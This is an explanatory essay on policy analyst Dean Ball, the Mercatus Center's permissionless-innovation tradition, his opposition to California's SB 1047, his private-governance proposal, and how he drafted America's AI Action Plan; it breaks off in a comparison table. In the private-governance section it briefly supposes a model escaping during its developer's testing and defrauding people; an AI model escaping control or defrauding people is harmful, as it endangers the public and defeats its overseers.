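# Dean Ball, the Mercatus Center and America's AI Action Plan

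## Dean Ball's ideas before he entered government

Dean Woodley Ball is an American policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence. From April to August 2025 he was a senior advisor at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and has little formal power over other agencies. In his online *Biography*, Ball calls himself the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, the 28-page federal strategy that the White House published on 23 July 2025. He came to OSTP from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours markets and light regulation. He left OSTP for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank formerly called the Lincoln Network. In July 2026 he moved to OpenAI to lead a policy team called Strategic Futures, as Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean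 Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Think-tank researchers seldom draft national strategies. Ball had also published more than a year's worth of essays and papers before he joined OSTP, so readers can compare his arguments with what the government later adopted and ask how much of it came from Mercatus.

Ball worked on state and local policy before he turned to AI. After a history degree in 2014, he joined the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, where he worked on state and local policy and then ran its Adam Smith Society. He later directed the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and managed a state and local governance programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *Dean Ball*, a short profile from the Roots of Progress Institute, he describes most of his career as state and local policy research that let him see government up close. He joined Mercatus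 in 2024, not in 2022 as some online profiles say. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, wrote in August 2024 that he had joined "earlier this year". *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*, Nihill's report for the trade outlet FedScoop, put his time at Mercatus at about a year when he left for OSTP.

### The Mercatus approach to technology

In technology policy, Mercatus is best known for permissionless innovation, the idea that government should allow new technologies by default and restrict them only when someone has shown harm. Its main statement is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), which Mercatus first published in 2014. Thierer spent twelve years at the centre before he moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. He contrasts the idea with the precautionary principle, under which innovators need officials'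 approval before they release anything. Thierer argues that precaution leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. Much of the dispute is about whether inventors should have to prove that a product is safe or regulators should have to prove that it is dangerous.

In practice this becomes a preference for existing law. Fraud committed with an AI model, for example, may need no new statute because fraud is already a crime. Mercatus researchers also study how regulations pile up over decades, and argue that governments should review old ones and repeal those that no longer do any good. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a firm tests a product under relaxed rules. The preference for existing law appears in nearly everything Ball wrote. Rule reviews and sandboxes do not appear in his essays on California's AI bill or his long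 paper on private governance, although the AI Action Plan contains both.

### SB 1047 and the state bills

Ball made his name by opposing SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast on which Ball was a guest, describes the final text. The bill would have applied to AI models above a threshold of computing power or spending. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year.

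Ball made an early version of his case in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog of Tyler Cowen, the economist who directs Mercatus. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced jail for failing to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. By the summer he had narrowed his objections to three, which he set out in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expected the bill's new regulator to lack expertise and to bend to political pressure. The bill also required developers to meet safety standards that, he wrote, did not yet exist. And its liability rules would make it hard to release the most advanced models openly, since a company cannot control what others do with a model that anyone can download.

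In the same essay, Ball defended permissionless innovation as plainly as he ever did in print. He credited the rise of software to a "more-or-less permissionless" system and wanted anyone who would change it to meet a high burden of proof. But he conceded, as a stricter follower of the principle might not have, that if AI became dangerous enough, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest-touch ways to deal with it. He did not think AI was that dangerous yet, and he promised to change his mind if the evidence changed.

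Ball returned repeatedly to his argument about the regulator. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, he asked readers to imagine themselves as an official in an agency whose only job is to police catastrophic AI risk. In his scenario, no catastrophes occur, but the official still has a budget to defend and a career to make. Meanwhile, parents start to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency regulates the models those parents use, so the official re-examines the developer's safety paperwork, finds it vague, and perhaps sues. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

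Ball's story is a small example of public choice economics, a school long established at George Mason that treats regulators as people with interests of their own. The story was hypothetical, and no such agency existed on which to test it. One reader replied under the essay that without a modest agency, the first big AI scandal would produce a broader law, written in a panic. That same week, Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed in *Lawfare*, an online legal journal, that Congress should preempt state regulation of AI models, or override it with federal law. Ball held a version of that position about a year before he joined the administration.

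After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024, Ball turned more of his attention to state bills against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had enacted such a law in May 2024, and legislators in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas were working on similar ones. These laws aim to stop AI from producing biased decisions, often by making companies assess the risks before they use it. Ball thought they would spread paperwork through the whole economy without settling what responsible use looks like. He also objected that several bills referred to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guidance document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He considered the framework overbroad but harmless as voluntary advice, and called it a disaster as a legal minimum.

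### Transparency and safety

Ball liked one thing in SB 1047. On the podcast after the veto he told Rozenshtein and colleagues that it was a good idea for the leading AI companies to publish their safety plans. Less than two weeks later he took this further with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been on the other side of the SB 1047 debate. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models:

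- A company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, without explaining how it got there. The government's AI Safety Institute could pass on the news and keep the company's name out of it.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety case, the argument for why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions for trade secrets.
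- Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, with the text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

None of these measures would require anyone to get permission to build or release a model, and the two men said explicitly that safety cases would not need a regulator's approval. In that respect, the proposal is compatible with Thierer's views. But they were willing to see the measures become law, and they based their case on what the public did not know about AI development rather than on harm that had already occurred. A strict reading of permissionless innovation does not obviously allow for laws justified in that way.

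In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, a Hyperdimensional essay written just after Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He thought the Biden administration had tied AI safety to its other causes, from bias to the environment, and so had turned many Republicans against the whole subject. A Trump administration, in his view, could separate the technical questions from the cultural ones, hire good scientists and work with the companies. As evidence that Trump might listen, he wrote that voters were worried, that Trump had voiced concerns of his own, and that Elon Musk was close to Trump. Most of this evidence is circumstantial, and Ball said he was describing an opportunity, not making a prediction. He still considered catastrophic risk a scientific question and did not think it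 justified strict rules.

He kept to this position in early 2025, weeks before he went to work for the new administration. As it dismissed federal employees who were still on probation, he defended the AI Safety Institute. Nihill reported his warning that such dismissals would be an "existential threat" to an institute where nearly everyone was on probation.

### Certification in exchange for liability protection

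On 19 February 2025 Ball recorded an interview for the economics podcast Macro Musings, whose host, David Beckworth, works at Mercatus (*Dean Ball on the Past, Present, and Future of AI*, 2025). About twelve of the 57 minutes were about policy, and almost twice as many were about the future of AI. Ball's policy programme at the time was the private governance of AI, which he presented that spring in a Hyperdimensional essay and then in a full paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025).

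The proposal starts from tort law, under which people sue others for injury or loss. A year earlier, Ball would not have counted lawsuits among the main dangers to AI development, but he now ranked them among the most severe. He reasoned that if a swindler cheats thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. An AI model is even more general than a telephone, so almost any misuse of it is in some sense foreseeable, and its developer could end up liable for whatever people do with it. Juries would have to settle technical questions on which experts disagree. He also thought that a company that discovers an unlikely but terrible risk has reason to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

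The exchange he proposed would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a public commission and gives it the power to license private standards bodies. Applicants have to show technical and legal competence, and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer picks one of the bodies, or stays out of the system and lives with existing law.
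3. The body certifies a developer that meets its standards, and audits it once a year.
4. In return the developer receives a safe harbour. If a user misuses the model and hurts someone, the victim can't sue the developer in tort.
5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws it for breaking the standards.
6. The commission audits the private bodies in turn and revokes the licence of any that has been negligent. Every developer under that body then loses its safe harbour.

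The last step is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which every company flocks to the most lenient certifier. Ball gave the example of two hypothetical companies certified by the same lax body. The body lets the first company skip an expensive security fix, and attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate, the body loses its licence, and both companies lose their protection, although the second did nothing wrong. The second company can find another certifier, but the first may struggle to do so.

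The paper proposed a narrower bargain than the essay. The essay offered protection from all tort liability in a state, but the paper's protection covers only misuse by users. A company would still be liable if a model escaped during the company's own testing and defrauded people. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Ball also allowed that legislators might cap the protection, for example by limiting it to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

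Ball gave much of the credit to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had already proposed competing private regulators in their work on "regulatory markets". He mainly added the public choice case for them. He argued that a single federal AI regulator would be a chokepoint where doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could all lobby against a technology that threatened their incomes. People distrust monopolies almost everywhere else, and he saw no good reason to exempt regulation.

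Critics who liked the general direction still found problems. Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* called it a strong proposal but questioned how it would cope with transformative AI, with development under national security conditions, and with the part it gives to liability. An article in The Dispatch argued that companies will join only if they fear lawsuits, so any other reform that reduces that fear weakens the scheme. The article also warned that governments would lose the habit of understanding the technology. That second worry seems harder to answer, because the commission has to judge whether a private body was negligent, and this takes much of the expertise that Ball doubted government could keep up to date. Ball had also faulted SB 1047 for relying on standards that did not exist, yet his private bodies would have to invent standards too. He would reply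 that several competitors are more likely to find good ones than a single agency is.

### Where he left the Mercatus tradition

By April 2025 Ball still shared the tradition's distrust of agencies and its faith in competition. He also still wanted prosecutors to enforce existing law against people who commit crimes with AI, but he no longer thought this was enough. If AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, he wrote, the police would have to chase each case while the model's developer had little or no duty to prevent the next one. He argued that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of newly emerged capabilities. His list of possible safeguards included giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

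Ball went furthest toward regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They argued that frontier AI statutes should cover the large developers themselves, whatever the model or its use. Ball otherwise accepted the rule in Thierer's book of waiting for harm and then applying laws such as the law of fraud, but here he made an exception for a handful of companies.

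### The problem of attribution

It is harder to say which of these ideas belong to Mercatus. Ball was also a nonresident senior fellow at FAI while he worked at Mercatus, and when he left government, FAI announced in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) that he would "rejoin the team". He was also a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private AI governance. In the private governance paper, Ball lists all three affiliations, thanks people at each, and states that the views are his alone.

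It is just as hard to tie individual texts to one institution. The byline in TIME gives Mercatus as his employer and omits FAI, but a day later FAI posted the same article as its own commentary, under the title *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). The Mercatus Center's staff page, *Dean W. Ball*, lists posts from his personal newsletter under "Expert Commentary". One of them is the private governance essay, and Ball wrote in a note at the top that it reflected some of his work for Fathom. In April 2025 he cited his paper with Ramakrishnan as a Mercatus publication, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in July.

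His White House appointment isn't clearly tied to Mercatus either. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the AI industry, attributes it to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP and a former FAI board member. That makes it risky to treat Ball as a representative of Mercatus, though it doesn't prove that FAI placed him in the White House.

Mercatus itself published briefs on state AI policy, on training workers to apply AI and on materials science, a paper on deepfakes, and a formal comment to NIST on open models. These are drier than the newsletter and drew less attention. But Mercatus has its firmest claim on them, so a match between them and the AI Action Plan would count most clearly as a match with Mercatus.

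## How Ball drafted the AI Action Plan and why he left

Work on the AI Action Plan began almost three months before Ball joined the government. On 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump called for the plan in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The plan was meant to keep the United States dominant in AI, and Trump gave three officials 180 days to write it: his science adviser (Michael Kratsios), his special advisor for AI and crypto (the investor David Sacks) and his national security adviser (then Mike Waltz). They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director, and any agencies Kratsios and Waltz considered relevant.

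The order does not put OSTP in charge, but Ball says the office got the lead role on the second or third day of the administration. His fullest account of the process, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, is an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, and it includes this claim. He was still at Mercatus that January, so he must have heard it from colleagues. OSTP then ran the public consultation, which fits his account.

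### The public comments

OSTP published a request for information on 6 February and accepted comments until 15 March. It ran the consultation with NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD's official archive, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, contains the 10,068 responses that remained after staff removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. The request invited comments from a range of groups, including academics, companies, industry groups and state, local and tribal governments. According to the White House, the responses covered topics from chip manufacturing to worker training.

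Ball read many of the comments after he arrived. He told Statecraft that a small share were extremely useful, such as specific proposals on electricity for data centres, which helped him catch up on the subject. Dairy farmers' groups also commented. He wanted a section on agriculture but did not find enough measures he felt sure about. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day in government, he said the drafters had turned down many great ideas from the public to keep the plan short and focused. He gave few examples of comments that changed the text, so it is hard to say how much the consultation mattered.

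He had also worked on the consultation from the outside. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview about his time in the White House, he mentioned notes he had made in February while drafting something for the request for information. He had looked at them again that day and found them "pretty close" to the plan. He was a Mercatus research fellow in February, so this is about as direct a link as he has drawn between his time there and the final text. But he did not quote from the notes, and Mercatus was not his only affiliation.

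### Ball's arrival and the first draft

Ball says he never sought a job in the administration. After the November 2024 election, he published a list of things he thought the next government should do, and people he knew who were about to join it contacted him. Through them he spoke with Kratsios, who asked if he would like to join the government. In *Know Thyself*, his resignation post on Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that Kratsios had also asked him to lead the drafting of the plan.

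The hiring then took several months. Congress gives OSTP a small budget that hardly grows, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits. Ball's biography at the Hoover Institution lists a second post from this period, as a strategic advisor on AI at the National Science Foundation, which fits that pattern. The paperwork came through on what turned out to be his last day at Mercatus, and he started in government the following Monday. Dille, who covered his career for the trade outlet MeriTalk, dates his arrival to mid-April.

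By then almost half of the 180 days had passed. OSTP already had people working on AI, including Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who was its senior policy advisor on the subject, MeriTalk reported at the time. It is unclear how much they had written. In a September 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball says he held the pen "from a blank sheet of paper to finished product". He told Statecraft that he held it for the vast majority of the process, so someone else may have held it before him. Both statements could be true if his colleagues had gathered comments and settled the broad aims but had not yet produced a text. That seems the most likely reading, though it rests on Ball's wording in two places.

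Ball wrote the first draft in roughly his first two weeks, before the demands on his time became too heavy. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that it was complete by the end of April or early May and that only a handful of people had it on their computers. In one interview he said the draft was 75% similar to the published plan, and in another he said between two thirds and 75%. Both figures are estimates from memory. He says the draft already had the strategic objectives and a good number of the recommended actions, but he also compares it to a blurry photograph that the agencies later brought into focus. An objective could therefore have stayed the same from April to July while the actions recommended under it changed a good deal.

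### The official authors

Ball's name is not among the official authors. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, he credited it to Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, named the same three. Rubio signed as national security adviser, a job he took over from Waltz on 1 May, at about the time Ball finished his first draft. Rubio's authorship therefore came with the office and is little evidence of who wrote the text.

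Sacks is a more serious rival for the credit. In June 2025 ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consulting firm, called him the plan's "lead architect". On the day the plan was published, Steakin (2025) reported for ABC News that Sacks and OSTP had developed it. Sacks had been speaking publicly for the administration's AI strategy, and the executive order made him partly responsible for the plan. He may well have set the direction while Ball wrote the text, which would be consistent with Ball's description of himself as the "primary staff drafter".

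Krishnan's and Lynne Parker's roles are harder to establish. Parker was OSTP's principal deputy director while the comments came in, before Ball joined the office. Ball mentions neither Krishnan nor Parker in his launch post or his resignation post. Dille reported that Ball thanked Krishnan and Sacks on X when he left, but this doesn't show who contributed what.

The best outside confirmation of Ball's role comes from Kratsios, who thanked him on X for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". Kratsios was Ball's boss and one of the plan's three official authors, so he was in a position to know, but farewell messages are often generous and this one gives no details. FAI credited Ball with "a key role in drafting" when it announced his hiring. Ball is the only source for the 75% figure and for how the agencies reviewed the text.

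### Holding the pen

In Washington, the person who "holds the pen" keeps the master copy of a document and decides what goes into it. Ball explained to Statecraft why this gives a junior official real power. Many agency comments simply improve the text, but when one agency wants a change that another opposes, the person with the pen has to settle it. Ball says every agency wanted a mention in every recommendation, so someone had to decide which agencies would get one.

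Much of Ball's job was clerical. White House staff can't use Google Docs, a restriction Ball attributes to the Presidential Records Act, so colleagues sent him separate Word files and he merged them by hand.

Ball's position grew stronger in late May, when Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, the White House body that usually dominates technology policy. OSTP took over many of the council's technology projects, and Ball took over nearly everything on AI. He thought this made OSTP more powerful inside the White House and perhaps a little weaker outside it, because a cabinet secretary can more easily resist the White House when the council isn't involved. OSTP had only 25 or 30 people by the time he left, and he had heard that it had about 150 under President Biden.

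Ball still checked his plans for the process with more senior officials, and he says that a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's aims even when the staffer thinks he knows better. On his last day, he told Frazier and Rozenshtein that everything he had cared deeply about and pushed for had made it into the plan. But in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he regretted that detailed work on AI in hospitals and at the Department of Veterans Affairs had been left out for lack of time.

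In the same interview he conceded that the plan is relatively silent on AI governance, his main subject before he entered government. He said the administration had little interest in it in 2025, and he thought much of it belonged in legislation, whereas the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. Drafting the plan made it easier for Ball to include his ideas from Mercatus, but they also had to suit the administration and a document limited to executive action.

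### Clearance in pieces

Before the White House publishes a plan like this, the agencies that will have to carry it out normally clear it. White House staff usually show drafts of the whole plan to every agency with a stake in the subject and discuss them together. Ball did not want the entire government commenting on the entire AI strategy. He expected delays, leaks, and unhelpful comments from people whose background he would not know. He says officials often leak a proposal to kill it, because their superiors get angry when they read about it in the *New York Times*.

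So he cut the plan into pieces. It has three parts, each with roughly a dozen objectives, and each objective consists of a paragraph followed by a list of recommended actions. His method went like this:

1. For each objective, he worked out which agencies it named and which others had a stake in it.
2. He sent those agencies that paragraph and its list of actions, and nothing else. If only one of five actions concerned an agency, it still got all five. The Department of Commerce appears so often in the plan that it saw nearly all of it.
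3. He negotiated each piece separately, in what he describes as 20 to 40 processes that ran in parallel. He often visited the agencies in person to win over their leaders.
4. White House offices received the complete text about a month before publication and could comment on any of it.
5. The agencies saw the complete text at the very last minute, but he asked them to clear only their own parts.

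These exchanges took about two and a half months. Some were about wording, some about whether an agency had the staff and money to carry out a proposed action, and others about whether to take the action at all. The White House published the plan on 23 July, one day after the 180-day deadline.

Ball also rehearsed the arguments with AI. The White House does not allow language models on its computers, and he says he never showed one any of the plan's text. Instead he described an idea in general terms and asked how, for example, a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission would attack it. This let him prepare for objections and skip some early meetings. He also used the models to study the laws behind each recommendation. He insists that AI did not write or edit any of the plan, or supply its ideas.

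In his launch post, Ball called complaints about the review process misplaced and wrote that the agencies had consistently strengthened the text. He was still a government employee then, but he said much the same after he left. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that a lot of cool ideas would probably have died if everyone had been able to comment on everything. If he is right, limiting comments helped preserve the first draft, including whatever he had brought to it from his earlier work.

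The method also made it harder to catch possible conflicts between distant parts of the plan. An agency could object to its own tasks in the plan, but only the White House offices, and perhaps Commerce, could point out such conflicts in good time. Ball said in 2026 that the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy. He blamed a lack of time and said he would have spent another two months on the problem. Reviewing the plan in 20 to 40 pieces probably made the problem worse.

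### The executive orders

Ball could take these liberties because the plan is not binding. Trump did not sign it, and it only makes recommendations to agencies. But on the day it came out, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies. One promotes exports of American AI, one speeds up the building of data centres, and one bars "woke" AI from federal contracts, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). Ball says these orders went through the traditional process, with meetings of all the agencies concerned and a legal review. He thought this was right for anything legally binding, even if it was slower.

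Ball wrote in September 2025 that his first such meeting was a disaster and that a West Wing colleague rescued it. He came to think that a staffer should settle the big questions privately beforehand, so that the agencies can use the meeting to confirm those decisions and work on the details. By his fourth meeting, a veteran colleague was congratulating him.

Besides calling Ball the plan's main author, the Revolving Door Project's profile describes him as the "primary architect" of Order 14318, on permits for data centres, and Order 14320, on AI exports. The profile does not give a basis for this claim. Ball wrote in the September essay that he had led the drafting of the orders Trump signed that day, which supports the claim, but the watchdog may have relied on Ball's own account.

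There is slightly more evidence of Ball's role in the data centre order, because he has explained one of the choices behind it. Biden's order had concentrated on federal land, and the new one gave it less weight. Ball told Statecraft that he did not think a shortage of land was holding data centres back. He also worried that the government, as landlord, could write whatever it wanted into the leases. His definite view of this choice suggests that he did more than write up other people's decisions.

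Ball's statement would also cover the "woke AI" order, number 14319, which the Revolving Door Project does not credit to him. When Frazier and colleagues discussed it, Rozenshtein said that parts of the package seemed to have two authors, and that the order became much more cautious after an angry preamble. Ball agreed "in some ways". He would not repeat private conversations, but he defended the order as something "we" had done and described how its drafters had limited it to models the government buys. He clearly worked on the order, but he may not have written the preamble.

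### Research he had already done

Ball told Statecraft that he did most of his research for the plan before he took his White House job. This is easy to believe, because nobody could research several dozen policy areas from scratch in two weeks, and he has repeatedly advised people to work out their ideas before entering government.

But he was talking about his own research, and he was not the only contributor. He has also said he researched intensively in his first weeks to fill gaps in his knowledge. By his own account, he was a fairly narrow AI scholar before he joined, writing about liability, transparency, science and some manufacturing. He learned a great deal about the electricity grid in office, partly from the public comments. The statement is therefore good evidence that he arrived with a large part of the material, but it does not show which part, or whether he had worked on it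 for Mercatus, FAI, Fathom or his own newsletter.

### His departure

Ball left on 11 August 2025, 19 days after the plan came out and about four months after he started. In his resignation post he wrote that he had no policy disagreement with the administration and that nobody had pushed him out. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his exit did not mean one faction had beaten another.

Ball left mainly because he thought other people would be better at carrying out the plan. He had been asked to write it and believed he could do that very well. Implementing it would be management work, which he had done before without much enjoyment, and would require a knowledge of the federal government. He rated his own knowledge as only intermediate. He thought he might do a B-plus job, which he considered not good enough for the White House. He also changes his mind a lot, which he said is useful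 in a newsletter but a problem in government, because agencies can't follow a policy whose author keeps discarding parts of it.

Ball had also concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop ideas. In his September essay, he describes a new staffer being asked on the first day how a department should spend $27 million left over for technology. He might have half an hour to think about such a question that day, but by the end of the first month he would have five minutes, if he was lucky. He also couldn't publish a half-formed idea to get readers' reactions, because anything he wrote might upset a trade negotiation or alarm an industry. Before he started, he had written himself a letter warning that he might lose touch with reality in government, and he felt that the lack of public criticism was having that effect.

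Ball also left because he and his wife were expecting their first child. He had learned of the pregnancy the night before his first day at the White House.

These explanations deserve some caution because Ball gave them when he had strong reason to stay on good terms with his former colleagues. Kratsios's warm farewell is consistent with them but doesn't prove much. Ball's later comments are more persuasive. By June 2026 he was openly criticizing several of the administration's decisions, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned over one made after he left, the Department of War's move to label the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. By then he had little reason to hide an earlier dispute if one had made him quit.

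On the day he resigned, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) announced him as a senior fellow who would work on AI policy and new ways to govern emerging technologies. He planned to resume his weekly newsletter and help with the plan from outside government. He did not return to Mercatus, which FAI's announcement mentions only in a list of his former employers.

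## Which parts of the plan match Mercatus ideas

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the plan in an online database of AI policy, lists thirty objectives under three pillars. Fifteen objectives aim to speed up innovation by removing rules, funding science and getting businesses and agencies to use AI. Eight cover infrastructure, such as data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The other seven deal with diplomacy and security, including exports of American AI and checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

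A recommendation can count as a likely Mercatus contribution only if Ball or another Mercatus researcher had proposed it before April 2025. The case is stronger if few other groups had asked for the same thing, but other groups had asked for almost everything. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, used AI to sort the public comments on the plan. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 721 submissions from organisations and 4,784 separate recommendations. Individuals sent about 93% of the comments, and most of them wrote about AI and copyright, which the plan does not mention.

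Mercatus may not have responded to the early 2025 request for information. Searches find no response from the centre, though the NITRD archive could easily contain one that they missed. The draft Ball was working on that February may have been for another organisation, and he may never have sent it.

The best Mercatus text to compare with the plan is Matthew Mittelsteadt's *Shaping the AI Revolution* (2024), which offered federal leaders eleven policy options based on four principles: make agencies more adaptable, try engineering solutions before new rules, help AI spread through the economy, and regulate conduct instead of models. Only Mittelsteadt's name is on the cover, but a note credits the brief to a collaboration with Ball. Ball's *State AI Policy Principles* (2025), a one-page Mercatus brief dated the month he joined the White House, gave state officials the same four principles.

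### The review of federal rules

Near the top of the plan, the White House tells OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and then work with agencies on "appropriate action". It also tells the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to work with all agencies to find rules that unnecessarily hinder AI and revise or repeal them.

Mittelsteadt had proposed something similar nine months earlier. He wanted agencies to clarify which existing laws apply to AI, and OMB or another agency to combine their answers into a map of who regulates whom. Agencies would also flag laws that don't fit the technology. His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose one-time approval of medical devices suits a fixed product better than software that keeps learning. He also knew how such reviews can fail. In 2020 Trump ordered agencies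 to identify their powers over AI, but only 12% complied, probably because he was about to leave office and had put nobody in charge. The new plan names a lead office for both of its tasks.

However, Mittelsteadt mainly wanted clearer rules, while the plan emphasizes having fewer of them. In its March 2025 filing, the R Street Institute also endorsed the Special Competitive Studies Project's call for a comprehensive review of regulations that affect AI. It pointed out that the first Trump administration had told agencies in January 2020 to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI. Mercatus raised the idea early enough to influence the plan, but the White House could have taken it from those 2020 instructions instead.

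OSTP published its request for information on 26 September 2025, more than six weeks after Ball left. In the notice, which appeared in the Federal Register, OSTP sorted the barriers into five kinds:

- rules written for human operators, which agencies could often apply more flexibly, for example through waivers
- laws that cannot accommodate AI because they require a human decision-maker, and that Congress may have to change
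- laws that plausibly cover AI but leave companies unsure how to comply
- rules aimed directly at AI, such as guidance that stops federal workers from using it on their work computers
- weaknesses inside organisations, such as officials who don't know what flexibility they already have

OSTP added that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI. One of its examples was diagnostic software that updates continuously, which is similar to Mittelsteadt's FDA example. The notice is also closer in tone to his brief than the plan is. But medical software is a standard example in this debate, so the resemblance is weak evidence that OSTP had read his brief.

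The request drew 793 comments. Thomas Stratmann, an economist at George Mason University and senior research fellow at Mercatus, filed his on the last day. *Request for Information* (Stratmann, 2025) is almost entirely about how Native American tribal governments could use AI. It lists eight reforms, each with a responsible agency, a legal instrument and a measure of success. Agencies would by default treat tribes like states whenever an AI policy gives states discretion or a faster procedure. They would accept a tribe's own AI policy without asking for state approval if it was consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and federal privacy and security rules. Tribes could spend federal grants directly on AI services. Small pilot projects using anonymised data would get faster approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Outsiders would need a licence to use cultural knowledge a tribe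 had marked as restricted. Stratmann suggested testing the main reforms with 14 tribes and publishing the results every quarter.

Most of these proposals would cut duplicate approvals without new legislation, which is in the Mercatus tradition. But they are poor evidence that Mercatus influenced the plan, because Stratmann was answering a question that the White House had already decided to ask. He drew on his own research on tribal economies, not on Ball's work. He also used the NIST framework as a test that tribal policies would have to pass, whereas Ball had called the framework a disaster as a legal minimum. The R Street Institute (2025) answered the same request with proposals closer to the plan's main concerns. It asked for more choice of electricity suppliers for data centres, quicker connection of power plants to the grid, and simpler permits.

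### Likely matches with Mercatus

The plan matches Mercatus ideas most closely on AI adoption. America's AI Action Plan describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. Mittelsteadt had already argued in his brief that an invention matters little if nobody uses it, and that society learns about a technology's dangers largely by using it.

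To encourage AI adoption, the White House recommends regulatory sandboxes, which Mercatus researchers have long favoured. Companies and researchers would test AI tools under agencies such as the FDA and share their data and results. But Mittelsteadt did not include sandboxes among his options, and Ball had not taken them up either. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, had a much more detailed version. In *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson and Smith (2025) described a federal sandbox, which they compared to a programme in Utah. Companies would use shared template agreements to negotiate temporary relief from the rules of several agencies.

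Mercatus has a better claim to have influenced the plan on open models. It had filed a comment on them with NIST, and Ball had opposed SB 1047 partly because it would make companies reluctant to release them. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, and recommends giving academics and start-ups better access to computing power. But R Street and IFP also supported open models in their filings, and IFP wanted the government to host them free or at a subsidised price. R Street noted that Vice President JD Vance already strongly supported open models, so the White House needed little persuading from Mercatus.

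The plan also proposes a financial market in computing power. Start-ups and academics often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies, which many of them can't afford. Spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, would let them buy smaller amounts for immediate or later use. This sounds like something a Mercatus economist would suggest, but no Mercatus or Ball text proposing it before April 2025 has come to light. The idea may well have come from industry. The San Francisco Compute Company, a start-up that sells computing time, had made the same complaint about long contracts. It said two weeks on a cluster of 128 advanced chips cost about $2.8 million, because nobody would rent out that much for less than a year, and promised to bring the price down to $100,000. Interest in the idea has since grown. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026)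 described efforts to trade compute futures, and GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, reported that the federal futures regulator had asked for public comments on compute markets.

### Ball's other think tank

The Foundation for American Innovation answered the request for information, though Mercatus apparently did not. The foundation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) came out in March, a month before Ball joined OSTP, and many of its proposals are close to the plan's final text.

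| Recommendation in the plan | Mittelsteadt, October 2024 | Foundation for American Innovation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Study AI's effect on jobs with existing federal statistics | Regular surveys of AI adoption | Better data on mass layoffs |
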